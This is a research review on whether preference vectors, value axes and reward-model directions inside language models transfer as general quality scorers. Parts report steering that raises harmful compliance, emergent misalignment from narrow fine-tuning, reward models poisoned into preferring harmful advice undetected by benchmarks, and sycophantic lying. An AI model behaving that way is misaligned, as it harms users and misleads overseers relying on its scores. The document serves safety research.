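Here x is the list of activations, b is a constant and w is what Gilg and colleagues call the preference vector. This vector is a score direction like the one in a reward model, except that the labels come from the model's own choices between tasks rather than from human judgments.

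| Test of the preference vector | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation with utilities of held-out tasks | 0.867 | 0.943 |
| The same, with the task's topic left out of training | 0.834 | 0.872 |
| Gap between true and false statements (Cohen's d) | 1.9 | 1.27 |

For the second row, Gilg and colleagues sorted the tasks into 14 topics and tested the probe on each topic in turn after training it on the other 13. The squared correlation is the share of the variation in utility that the probe accounts for. Testing on a held-out topic lowers that share from 75% to 70% for Gemma and from 89% to 76% for Qwen, which is a modest loss for a content shift. But they pooled the predictions for all 14 topics before calculating the correlation, so a probe that got only each topic's average utility right would already score well. The figures don't measure how well the probe ranks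 two tasks within an unfamiliar topic, which is closer to what a scorer has to do.

The third row uses quite different material, 500 true and 500 false common-sense statements that both models answer correctly when asked. Cohen's d is the difference between the two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, a random true statement outscores a random false one 91% of the time on Gemma and 82% of the time on Qwen. Unlike Marks and Tegmark's truth directions, which came from statements labeled true or false, this probe learned only from choices between tasks. The preference vector therefore seems to reflect something broader than a preference for certain tasks.

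### Does the probe read a preference or a description?

A probe can predict a model's choices without measuring anything like a preference. For example, chat models usually avoid harmful requests, so a detector of harmful content would correctly predict many of their choices.

To check for this, Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe on the same utilities, using the output of a text encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B. A text encoder turns text into a list of numbers representing its content, and this one plays no part in the chat model's choices. If a description of the task were enough to predict the choices, the second probe should do as well as the first. It did worse for both chat models, and the gap was larger on new topics.

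A harder test changes the preference and keeps the task the same. Gilg and colleagues paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless request on the same topic, and filled the assistant's turn with a response that carried out the request. They read both probes at the end of that response, first with no persona and then after a prompt telling the model to play a character who delights in suffering. The table shows the average score for harmful responses minus the average for harmless ones.

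| Probe | Default assistant | Evil persona |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preference vector in Gemma | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The encoder also receives the persona prompt, which shrinks its gap by about two thirds, but it still scores harmful responses lower. In Gemma's activations the order reverses, matching what the evil character would choose. This reversal fits a direction for "favoured by the character the model is playing" rather than one for "harmful".

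A new persona changes the criterion for "good", and the preference vector partly changes with it. The evil persona's utilities correlate at −0.146 with the default assistant's, but a probe trained only on the default assistant predicts them with a correlation of +0.243. Across all 42 ordered pairs of seven personas (including the default assistant), a probe trained on the first persona predicted the second persona's utilities better than the first persona's own utilities did.

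But the probes also keep much of the standard they were trained on. When Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on one of the six prompted personas and tested it on another, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with the training persona's utilities and only 0.43 with the tested persona's. A quality scorer that behaved the same way would still agree more with the helpfulness labelers than with the poetry editor when applied to poetry.

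The encoder comparison supports only limited conclusions. The clean reversal occurs only in Gemma and only at the end of the response. In Qwen, and in Gemma at the end of the request, the gap between harmful and harmless tasks narrows towards zero but does not reverse. The encoder isn't purely descriptive, because Gilg and colleagues trained its probe on utilities. The encoder's ranking of true and false statements reverses when the prompt is an instruction to lie, and at the end of the request it separates harmful from harmless tasks better than the preference vector does.

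The tests that change a single sentence are probably more convincing. Gilg and colleagues gave the model a ten-sentence biography and changed only one sentence, for instance from a fascination with talks about AI to finding them painfully dull. When the two versions were compared, the probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 cases on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. This shows that the score for a fixed task changes when the stated preference changes. It doesn't completely rule out the descriptive account, because a good enough description would include the changed sentence.

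Gilg and colleagues also tested whether the direction affects choices. They added the preference vector to Gemma's activations over the text of one task and subtracted it over the text of the other. At a strength of 6% of the activations' average size, Gemma chose the task with the added vector about 99% of the time, while a random direction of the same size had no effect. The same methods produced no comparable shift in Qwen's choices, even though the probe predicts Qwen's choices better than Gemma's.

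Steering Gemma upwards along the vector also raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. On ordinary prompts, the model's rating of its own willingness on a ten-point scale went from 0 at one extreme of steering to "12/10" at the other. The vector therefore seems to represent willingness to go ahead more than a judgement of quality.

Gilg and colleagues also found several probes at right angles to one another that all predict the model's choices, so this is not its only direction for good. They claim only that such a direction exists. Retraining the model can also make a probe stop working. When they trained a sadistic character into Qwen's weights, instead of describing one in the prompt, the original probe's predictions had a correlation of −0.10 with the new model's utilities. A probe trained on the sadistic model itself reached 0.71, so its preferences were still readable,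 but along a different direction.

### Whether the work is going well

In reinforcement learning, the value of a situation is the reward a learner can expect from that point on. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for an internal direction in Qwen3-8B that similarly indicates, partway through a task, whether the current approach is likely to succeed.

They built it from 300 scripted guessing games. The player must rewrite a paragraph to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. After a success or five failures, the player gets a new paragraph with the same rule. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the player's turns so that the player discovered the rule at a chosen point and then always succeeded on the first attempt.

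The axis comes from the first paragraph after the discovery. If the player writes "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it", the dash is the moment at which the paragraph meets the rule. Jiang and colleagues average the activations over the words after the dash, subtract the average over the words before it, and then average this difference over all the games:

v = average over games of (mean activation after the rule is met − mean activation before)

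The value of any other text is the average cosine similarity between its activations and v.

On 25 rules not used to construct it, the axis separated words before and after the crucial moment with an AUROC above 0.95. However, a direction that only tracked position could also do well, because the words after that moment always come later in the paragraph, both in construction and in testing. The tests outside the game therefore matter more.

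Jiang and colleagues had the model answer 455 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and then asked whether it thought each answer was correct. The value just before its reply separated confident cases from unconfident ones with an AUROC above 0.75. Solutions in which the model changed course, with phrases such as "Wait" or "Let me reconsider", had lower values on average than other solutions at the same stage, and the value dropped sharply at the change. Pushing the activations towards high value made the model change course less often, and pushing them towards low value had the opposite effect. These results concern the model's stated confidence and its tendency to persist, which don't always match whether its answer is right.

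The coding test comes closer to measuring quality. Jiang and colleagues took 225 correct solutions to programming problems and damaged each in four ways: adding logical bugs, adding syntax errors, shuffling the lines and replacing variable names with single letters. The correct versions had a higher average value than each type of damaged version. The difference was largest for shuffled lines (Cohen's d of 1.05), followed by renamed variables (0.69), and smaller for logical bugs and syntax errors.

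The axis reacted more strongly to renamed variables than to real bugs, which is a bit worrying because renaming makes code harder to read but doesn't change how it works. Readability is part of good code, so this isn't necessarily a mistake, but it would also fit a direction that tracks how closely a text resembles ordinary code. Comparing the axis with a simple measure of how predictable each version is would help separate these explanations.

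Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model to pick an arbitrary target word, such as "grapefruit", from lists of unrelated items. They used direct preference optimisation, which makes chosen responses more likely and rejected ones less likely without a separate reward model. Before training, the target word had the highest value on the axis among the options in 21% of trials, which is about chance. After training, it did in 36.2%, although nothing in the training referred to the axis.

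They then gave 20 of these models programming problems and told them to use the preferred word when naming things in the code. The solutions became shorter, with fewer comments and fewer type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds). Other words had no such effect, and models trained to avoid a word wrote longer and more heavily explained code when they used it. Pushing the activations directly towards high value also makes the model explain its code less. Using a favoured word therefore seems to have made the model more confident about a program to which the word was irrelevant. A scorer based on this axis could similarly score a text higher for a feature that previous training happened to reward.

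The axis also varies between kinds of request for reasons that have little to do with the answers. Across 57,432 prompts from a public chatbot site, the value just before the model answered was highest for narrow requests, such as extracting a figure from a passage. The prompts with the lowest values included "is Taiwan China?" and a request for a one-paragraph synopsis of *Swan Lake*. The model did not show this pattern before it was trained as an assistant, so that training appears to have created it. Fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, raised the value for reference answers to new GSM8K questions but not for answers in MATH-500, a harder set. Comparing raw values across domains would therefore confuse the quality of the work with the model's familiarity with the domain.

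Jiang and colleagues also built a second direction, the boundary axis, which may be the better candidate for a general notion of good. It contrasts the first paragraph written after a +1 with the paragraph that earned that +1. When they pushed one of the words listed in the user's prompt upwards along the boundary axis, the model picked that word 44.1% of the time, up from 37.7%. The value axis had no such effect. They suggest that the boundary axis represents how likely something is to earn the user's approval, while the value axis represents the assistant's confidence in what it is doing. The evidence for that reading comes from choices among single words, a very different task from choosing between two essays.

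### An experiment with finished work

Suppose a user asks for a sonnet and gets two, one good and one bad. The preference vector gives both poems the same score if it is read at the end of the request, where Gilg and colleagues trained it, because neither poem exists yet. The value axis can give them different scores, but a higher score reflects the model's confidence that it will succeed. That confidence may well be higher for a smooth string of clichés than for an unusual image that a poetry editor would prefer. A model's choices can also differ from its confidence, since it might readily choose a problem it usually gets wrong and avoid a harmful task it could do easily.

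The two studies come closest to judging finished work when they read the preference vector on completed responses and the value axis on damaged code. These tests measure whether something is wrong with a text, not which of two poems, proofs or designs is better when both are sound.

A direct test would start with pairs of finished pieces that answer the same brief, with a verdict from people who know the field. The shared brief keeps the task's appeal and difficulty constant, so neither can explain a difference in score. The researcher would leave the directions unchanged and read them at the end of each piece. It would be worth testing each piece both as the user's submission and as the assistant's output, because Jiang and colleagues found that training raised the value of a preferred word only when the word was in the assistant's turn.

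For each domain, the test would report the direction's pairwise accuracy alongside that of the text encoder, a surface baseline and a probe trained on the domain itself. In some pairs, the better work should be the less polished one, such as a clumsy but valid proof paired with a fluent one containing a false step, or a rough but more original poem paired with a smooth, generic one. If the direction beat the encoder and the surface baseline on poems, proofs and designs, including these pairs, that would be strong evidence for a general notion of good. If it did well on proofs but fell to about 50% on poems, it would more likely be tracking correctness or confidence.

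### Expected success from one maths test to another

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, also studied expected success and tested transfer directly. They trained a small two-layer network to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly from its activations at the end of the question. Because the network has two layers, it isn't strictly a single direction. It still worked when they kept less than 1% of the entries in the activations. They call the entries they kept value neurons.

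Such a network, trained for Llama 3.1 8B on MATH500, reached an AUROC of 0.692 on GSM8K. Asking the model how confident it was gave 0.640, and question length alone gave 0.661. The learned signal carried over from one set of maths problems to another, but question length alone gave more than four fifths of the same advantage over guessing.

Predictions improve when the network is given a finished answer. On another maths dataset, the AUROC at the end of the response was mostly above 0.8. However, Xu and colleagues sampled one answer per question, so the AUROC compares answers to different questions. A network that detected hard questions would score well even if it couldn't distinguish better from worse answers to the same question.

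Xu and colleagues provide better evidence on that point with a related network, which they trained to predict how much each paragraph of a solution changes the chance of success. They then had the model write four candidates for each next paragraph and continue with the one the network scored highest. With a network trained on MATH500, the model solved 94.4% of GSM8K problems, compared with 90.7% when it continued with a random candidate. The network's ranking of alternative continuations therefore helped on a dataset it was not trained on. But the method needs a clear signal of right and wrong for training, and Xu and colleagues note that they have not tested it on open-ended writing.

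### Separate directions for separate qualities

Some researchers build a separate direction for each quality instead of looking for one general direction. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SkillEval*, score agent skills, which are reusable instruction documents that an AI agent reads before starting a task. They score six qualities, including whether the document makes clear when to use it, gives concrete technical details and covers common failures. For each quality, they collect strong and weak documents that are otherwise as similar as possible, take the difference of means in a frozen model and remove the part that tracks length.

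Among 518 documents held out from training, strong documents scored higher on average than weak ones on all six directions. The gap was 1.94 standard deviations of the training scores for clarity about when to use the skill, but only 0.75 for completeness of the workflow. Han and colleagues take this variation as support for using separate directions instead of a single score. That doesn't quite follow, because one overall direction might also separate some kinds of weakness more clearly than others.

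Their results on usefulness, if anything, suggest the opposite. They measured how much each skill raised an agent's pass rate, then predicted that gain from each of the five scores separately. The correlations between predicted and actual gains were almost identical, from 0.779 to 0.787, and using all the scores together gave 0.716. If the five directions measured clearly different things, we would expect some to predict usefulness better than others, and the combination to do better than any single score. The directions may mostly reflect the same general difference between careful and careless documents.

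A document can be well written and still be of little help with a particular task, so even a perfect score for the document would not establish how much it helps. The same spreadsheet skill raised the pass rate by up to 66.7 points more on one task than on another. Each pass rate comes from only three runs, so some of that difference may be noise.

Steering a model with a small set of labelled examples is a faster way to get a separate scorer for each domain. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) describes a method that uses up to 130 examples per benchmark category. It records the average activations of the model's attention heads (components that move information between words) while the model judges the examples, then searches for the most useful subset of heads. To score a new response, the method inserts those averages, prompts the model to judge whether the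 response meets the criterion, and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score.

With Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the base model, this raised overall accuracy on RewardBench from 72.0% for a plain prompted judge to 77.2%, and accuracy reached 76.1% with only 12 examples. The effect was much larger on PreferenceHack, a test in which the wrong answer has a feature that judges tend to overrate. When that feature was extra length, the prompted judge chose correctly only 1.4% of the time, while the steered model did so 78.4% of the time after 80 examples.

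The paper predicts weaker results in broad domains such as mathematics, where a few examples can't represent every kind of problem. Its evidence on this is mixed. On RewardBench, the gain over the prompted judge was 8.2 points for reasoning, which is mostly mathematics and code, and 2.1 for safety. On a benchmark that combines images and text, the gain was 2.6 points for mathematics and 18.5 for safety. Each category had its own examples, so these results show that a model can adopt a new standard from a few examples, but not that a direction built for safety would work in other domains.

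### The same direction in a different writing task

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested how well steering vectors transfer to new tasks. They built vectors for 36 style features, such as formal tone, rhetorical questions and rhyme. Each vector is the difference in mean activations between answers with and without the feature, using answers to short general questions such as what makes a good cup of coffee. They then added the vectors to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B during 125 summarisation tasks and 100 email-writing tasks.

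Even on the original kind of question, some vectors worked better than others. Those for bullet points, step-by-step structure and formal tone worked well in both models, while those for rhyme, screenplay format and conditional expressions were among the least effective in both. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for features that affect a whole text and resemble what models already tend to write. Rhyme matters mostly at the ends of lines, so adding the same vector at every word is a crude way to produce it.

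Many vectors weakened on the new tasks, more of them in summaries than in emails. The vectors for second-person writing and for organising text under headings transferred poorly in both models, while the one for tweet style grew stronger. Part of the change may come from the measurement, since one judge model scored the original answers from 0 to 100 and a different one scored the summaries and emails on a five-point scale. This difference in scoring can't easily explain why some features weakened and others grew stronger, so the vectors probably depend on the kind of text they came from.

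However, steering requires a direction to produce a feature in new text, while scoring only requires it to detect the feature in existing text. In Qwen-3.5-122B, the preference vector predicted choices with a correlation of 0.943 but had no comparable effect when Gilg and colleagues tried to steer with it. A vector for formal tone that fails to make a summary formal might still rank a formal summary above a casual one.

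## If a scorer's preference is reversed in one domain, what happens in the others?

The transfer tests described so far measure how well an unchanged scorer does on new material. A stricter test is to reverse the scorer's preference in one domain and check whether its preferences in other domains change too. If the scorer uses the same internal features to judge medical and legal advice, training it to prefer bad medical advice should also make it prefer bad legal advice. If it judges the two separately, its ranking of legal advice should stay roughly the same.

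The idea comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by training GPT-4o to write insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports the same effect from training on incorrect answers in each of eight other domains, including health, law and mathematics. For example, a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Training on correct answers in the same domains did not have this effect.

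Different harmful datasets can change a model in similar ways. Soligo and colleagues computed a misalignment direction in each of several models trained on such datasets, and the cosine similarities between these directions were mostly above 0.8. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, compared the shifts in a model's activations after training on bad medical, financial and sports advice. The similarity between the shifts was 0.90, against 0.11 for matched random changes to the model.

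However, the similarity doesn't extend to every dataset. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found a similarity of 0.77 between the medical and financial directions in one model, but −0.04 between the medical and insecure-code directions. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medically trained model's activations raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the medical direction lowered it to 1.3%.

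### Reward models trained to prefer bad advice

Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, applied this kind of training to two strong reward models, built on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. They fine-tuned each on 1,000 pairs of responses from a single domain, either medical or financial. Each pair had a sound answer and a plausible but harmful one, with the harmful one labeled as preferred. In one financial pair, the user has credit card debt and a new employer that matches pension contributions. The sound answer is to contribute enough to get the full match, and the harmful one is to give up the match until the debt is gone.

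They then tested the models on 799 new pairs from eight advice domains. A different language model wrote these pairs, so a preference for one model's writing style could not explain the results. The original Llama reward model preferred the sound answer every time. The table shows how often the fine-tuned versions preferred the harmful answer.

| Test domain | Politeness control | Trained on medical pairs | Trained on financial pairs |
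| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical | 22.2% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Financial | 3.0% | 83.0% | 100.0% |
| Career | 9.0% | 86.0% | 98.0% |
| Home and DIY safety | 11.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Legal | 13.0% | 97.0% | 100.0% |
| Relationships | 2.0% | 55.0% | 90.0% |
| Sports | 10.0% | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| Technology and security | 6.0% | 86.0% | 98.0% |

The preference for harm, averaged over the seven domains that each model did not train on, rose from 0% to 86.0% after medical training and 97.3% after financial training. (A summary table in the paper gives 94.9% for financial training, but the results for individual domains support 97.3%.) The Qwen reward model reached 91.4% and 95.1%, respectively. These effects are large, but most configurations come from a single training run and both reward models come from the same developer.

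The politeness control tests whether any narrow fine-tuning would do this. Puri and Prakash trained the control scorer on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was labeled as preferred. It preferred the harmful answer in 9.5% of the test pairs. Surface features may explain part of that, because the politer training answers were longer and more hedged, and the harmful test answers also contained more hedging. The rate rose to 19.4% when they updated all the model's weights instead of training a small set of added ones, so the control isn't entirely harmless.

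The control also required a smaller change in the model's preferences. The original reward model was nearly indifferent to politeness, choosing the politer answer in 40% of pairs, whereas the harmful training had to reverse a very strong preference. A closer match would reverse a strong preference unrelated to harm, such as the one for correct grammar. If that also made the model prefer harmful advice, the training would be teaching something more like "choose the worse answer".

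Transfer was weaker on eight open-ended questions commonly used to measure emergent misalignment. The Llama model preferred the harmful answer in 16.9% of these pairs after medical training and 36.9% after financial training, compared with 0.5% before training and 0.1% for the control. Much of the rise came from questions that resemble requests for advice. The medical and financial models preferred the harmful answer in 69% and 90% of pairs when a user said she'd had enough of her husband and asked what to do, but in only 0% and 3% when asked which historical figures to invite to dinner. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models, which gave less harmful answers to prompts whose activations were further from those of the training data.

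Puri and Prakash also fine-tuned the ordinary language models that the reward models were built from. Training Llama to reproduce the harmful answers raised its preference for harm from 24.8% to about 55%, and direct preference optimisation on the full pairs raised it to about 70%. Qwen started at 22.5% and stayed below 50% with either method. They conclude that reward models are more vulnerable than language models, but the measurements aren't quite comparable. A reward model's score is its output, while they measured a language model's preference by which answer it was more likely to write, after adjusting for length. The Llama model that reached about 70% gave no misaligned answers in 800 responses of its own, so a model that ranks harmful text higher doesn't necessarily write it.

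### Compression and rotation

The scalar head's score, w·h, can also be written with the angle α between the weights w and the final activations h:

r = |w| × |h| × cos α

An angle below 90° gives a positive score, and a smaller angle gives a higher one. The next table shows the angles for the average activation of each kind of answer in the Llama reward model.

| Version of the model | Angle for sound answers | Angle for harmful answers | Average lead of the sound answer |
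| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 77.9° | 92.8° | 37.06 |
| Politeness control | 89.9° | 91.1° | 2.98 |
| Trained on medical pairs | 90.0° | 89.0° | −2.63 |
| Trained on financial pairs | 90.3° | 88.9° | −3.56 |

Fine-tuning rotated w by less than half a degree and hardly changed the length of h, so the scores changed because the activations changed direction. The angle between the activations for sound and harmful answers fell from 27.6° to about 4°, and it fell just as much in the control. After harmful training only, the activations also rotated so that harmful answers ended up closer to w than sound ones.

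Compression happened before the preference reversed. After 10 of the 63 training steps, it had removed about 70% of the original difference in angle to w, but the models preferred harmful answers in at most 8.1% of pairs. Puri and Prakash have not shown that a reward model must compress before its preference can reverse. Direct preference optimisation made the Llama language model prefer harmful answers while pushing the two kinds of activation further apart.

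All texts share the same w by design, so the informative result is that training on medical pairs also changed where legal and DIY advice lay relative to w. This spread may look larger than it is because the gap between sound and harmful answers shrank from 37 points to about 3, so a small spillover from one domain to another is enough to reverse the order. The 97.3% therefore shows how widely the reversal spread, but it doesn't measure how much of the original model's judgement the domains shared.

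### A good average hid the reversal

The change lowered RewardBench 2 scores only slightly. The Llama reward model's overall score fell from 83.8% to 79.0% after financial training and to 78.5% after medical training. Both versions still scored higher than the unmodified Qwen reward model, at 77.9%. A developer choosing by overall score would therefore have picked either retrained Llama model over the Qwen model, even though the Llama model almost always preferred harmful advice and the Qwen model never did in the same test.

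Even the safety section gave only a weak warning, with accuracy falling from 96.3% to 89.8% and 85.3%. One likely reason is that such tests focus on whether to refuse a dangerous request, while the training pairs contained bad answers to innocent questions. Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. Fine-tuning shrank the spread of the Llama model's scores by a factor of three to six on every section of the benchmark.

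Damage from random label errors can be just as hard to detect. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on Anthropic's preference data after randomly swapping the chosen and rejected labels in some pairs. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered pairwise accuracy by only 0.9 points. A small drop is expected because random errors partly cancel out, but it means that checking overall accuracy would probably not reveal the problem. Puri and Prakash's reversal was systematic and nearly complete, but it was hidden in the average because the benchmark contained little material of the affected kind.

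### Sound advice is only one criterion

All eight of Puri and Prakash's domains consist of advice, and the better answer is always the sound one, so moving from medicine to law changes the content but not the criterion. The result is good evidence that these reward models use shared features to judge the soundness of advice in different fields, but it is no evidence that literary quality depends on the same features.

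For mathematics, the benchmark results suggest separate features. The Llama model's score on the mathematics section fell from 78.1% to 72.1% after financial training and to 75.4% after medical training, while the Qwen model's score changed by at most about one percentage point. Factuality also held up fairly well, even though bad advice often relies on false claims. These scores would have collapsed if the training had simply reversed the models' judgement of quality.

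The language-model experiments appear to conflict with this, because Wang and colleagues found that training GPT-4o on wrong answers to mathematics questions also made it malicious in other domains. They explain this by suggesting that the model takes on a different character. They decomposed its activations into separate features and found one, which they call the "toxic persona", that was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it reduced misbehaviour in the misaligned ones. If the same sort of character would write both wrong mathematics and malicious text, training on one could produce the other even if the model had no common scale of quality. The preference vector behaved somewhat similarly, since its scores changed with the persona the model was playing.

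### From bad taste to bad behaviour

The most direct test of transfer from one criterion to another is a forum report by Woodruff (2025), *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*. Models misaligned by training on medical disinformation, lies or cheating tended to express unpopular tastes in art and music. Woodruff tested the reverse by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on harmless answers to open-ended questions about taste, which expressed unpopular preferences such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The resulting model gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on the usual evaluation questions.

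To check whether training a model to express preferences was enough to cause the misalignment, Woodruff repeated the experiment with popular tastes, which produced notably less misalignment. Unpopular tastes still had an effect when the training answers expressed them mildly and explained them at length, and the result also held for Qwen2.5-32B. Woodruff took the initial list of tastes from those that misaligned models had already expressed, so another set of unpopular tastes might have a weaker effect.

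Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B and got a smaller effect, with 5.88% of coherent answers misaligned. On the same answers, the rate was 3.72% with one judge model and 8.02% with another. Training on harmless answers with a scatological theme, a dataset Bostock (2025) introduced in *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, produced almost as much misalignment (4.52%). Gupta and colleagues point out that these rates don't show whether the cause is a change of persona, a loss of capability or a general weakening of safety training.

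Strangeness alone probably doesn't cause the effect. In an informal follow-up, *Will Non-Dual Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, the training answers used mystical language about universal awareness. These answers were at least as unlikely under the model as Bostock's, but training on them did not produce as much misalignment.

A commenter on Woodruff's report objected that the model may have learned to give unpopular answers rather than evil ones. Crime and out-of-tune recorders are both unpopular, so the usual questions don't distinguish between the two explanations. The commenter suggested asking about views that are unpopular but ethical. *The Other Alignment Problems* proposes instead that moral and aesthetic standards become entangled because training combines them in a single objective. This explanation is closer to the idea of a general axis of quality, but it remains a hypothesis.

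Li and colleagues' measurements give mixed support for such an axis, because the similarity between misalignment directions depended on the format of the data. In Qwen2.5-32B, the direction from unpopular tastes had a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the direction from bad medical advice. When the researchers rewrote the aesthetic data as code, for instance as a function that returns a favourite kind of music, the similarity fell to −0.12. Rewriting the medical data as code produced a direction with a similarity of only 0.46 to the original medical one, so changing the format altered the direction more than switching from medicine to taste within a chat format. The code versions also caused less misalignment, which may have made their directions harder to estimate.

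Woodruff's models learned to express unpopular tastes, which differs from judging finished work, and unpopular music can be very good. A better experiment for scorers would train a reward model to prefer whichever of two poems experts judged worse, then test it on advice and mathematical proofs. The control would reverse an equally strong preference for something unrelated to literary quality. If only the poetry training reversed the other rankings, that would be much stronger evidence of a common axis than Woodruff's results. If the rankings of advice and proofs barely changed, the model probably scores poems using largely separate features.

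## Why does a direction transfer to some domains and not to others?

How well a scorer ranks work in a new domain depends on the angle between its direction and the one that fits the standard there, and on how the new material varies. Because this variation matters too, a scorer can rank work well even if the two directions look very different, and can fail when they look alike. The Mahalanobis cosine combines the angle and the variation in a single number.

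### How often two directions agree

Let d be the difference between the activations of two pieces of work from the target domain, first minus second. The scorer prefers the first piece when w·d is positive. Suppose another direction in the same representation, v, captures the target domain's standard, so people there prefer the first piece when v·d is positive. The scorer is then right whenever w·d and v·d have the same sign.

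Which piece comes first is arbitrary, so both quantities average zero. If they are also roughly Gaussian (bell-shaped), only the correlation between them matters:

c = wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw × vᵀΣv)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of d, a table of how much each entry varies across pairs and how much the entries vary together. The term wᵀΣw is the variance of the scorer's score differences, vᵀΣv is the variance of the score differences under the target standard, and wᵀΣv is the covariance between these two sets of differences. This correlation is called the Mahalanobis cosine, and it equals the ordinary cosine when all entries of d vary equally and independently.

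The share of pairs on which w and v agree follows in five steps:

1. Divide w·d and v·d by their standard deviations to get X and Y. This leaves their signs unchanged.
2. Write Y as cX + √(1 − c²)Z, where Z is independent of X and has the same variance.
3. Plot each pair of works at the point (X, Z). The cloud of points is round, so every direction from the centre is equally likely.
4. X changes sign along one line through the centre and Y along another. The angle between these lines is θ = arccos(c).
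5. X and Y have opposite signs only in two wedges between the lines, each with angle θ. Together the wedges cover 2θ out of the full circle of 2π, which is a share of θ/π.

Share of pairs in agreement = 1 − arccos(c)/π

| Mahalanobis cosine | Angle θ | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90° | 50% |
| 0.5 | 60° | 67% |
| 0.9 | 26° | 86% |

A direction with a cosine of 0.9 to the target standard still misranks one pair in seven. Most of these errors fall on pairs that the target standard rates almost equal. Real labels are noisy, so measured accuracy would normally be lower than these figures. The 73% agreement between the helpfulness scorer and the poetry editor in the first worked example comes from applying the formula to the special case where variation is equal in all directions.

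Because c is a correlation between scores, a researcher can calculate it for any two scorers, including prompted judges, that have rated the same pairs.

### An example where the ordinary cosine misleads

Suppose the activations have two entries, clarity and explicitness (how far a piece spells out its message). Helpfulness labelers reward both, with weights w = (1, 3). A poetry editor also rewards clarity but dislikes explicitness, with weights v = (1, −3). The ordinary cosine between w and v is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which suggests that the scorer would rank most poems backwards.

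Now suppose that the poems vary a lot in clarity, with a variance of 1, and hardly at all in explicitness, with a variance of 0.01. Then Σ = diag(1, 0.01), and:

wᵀΣv = 1 − 9 × 0.01 = 0.91

wᵀΣw = vᵀΣv = 1 + 9 × 0.01 = 1.09

c = 0.91/1.09 ≈ 0.83

The scorer agrees with the editor on about 81% of pairs. Their dispute over explicitness is real, but these poems rarely bring it up. A more varied collection would:

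| Variance of explicitness | Mahalanobis cosine | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.83 | 81% |
| 0.05 | 0.38 | 62% |
| 0.11 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.25 | −0.38 | 37% |
| 1 | −0.80 | 20% |

Only the content changes from row to row; the scorer and the editor stay the same. That change alone takes the scorer from good to much worse than chance, because the scorer's criterion differs from the editor's in a way that did not show up in the narrower material. A good result on one set of poems is therefore weak evidence about a set that varies in other ways.

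The ordinary cosine can also overstate how often two directions agree. The directions (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8, but they order only 19% of pairs the same way when the first entry of the data has a variance of 0.01 and the second has a variance of 1.

### Truth, the best-studied case

The most detailed evidence on this geometry comes from experiments on truth and deception. Applying their results to quality scorers is an inference, because they don't measure the quality of finished work. The same mathematics applies, since these experiments also fit a direction to labels in one domain and test it in another. But people agree far more about whether Paris is in France than about which of two poems is better, so quality may well transfer less easily than truth.

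In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) collected five kinds of statements: definitional ("a triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. They fitted linear probes for each kind to the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. Probes fitted on any one kind transferred well to the others. For example, the AUROC was 0.99 when a probe fitted on definitional statements was tested on empirical ones.

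Probes trained on other kinds of truth transferred poorly to sycophantic lying, scoring around 0.55, which is close to chance. To collect such lies, Ying and colleagues had the model answer science and mathematics questions, then asked again after a supposed expert had stated a preferred answer. They counted it as a lie if the model gave up its original answer to agree with the user.

In another dataset, called "expectation-inverted", the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest. A true statement then violates the user's expectation, so the dataset labels it as a lie. A probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth. A probe that had learned only literal truth, with the labels reversed, would have scored close to 0, so this one seems to have learned mostly literal truth mixed with something else. This is close to a pure criterion shift, because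 the material is still plain true and false statements.

Across all pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine between the probes predicted the AUROC in the new domain with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine probably does worse because it gives equal weight to every dimension, including thousands in which the data barely differ. The activations have 8,192 entries but vary along fewer than about 200 dimensions.

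In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) repeated the analysis on other layers, smaller models and other tasks, such as gender classification. The Mahalanobis cosine had an R² of at least 0.93 every time, while the ordinary cosine ranged from 0.06 to 0.72. For the original model and layer, they report an R² of 0.44 for the ordinary cosine instead of 0.56.

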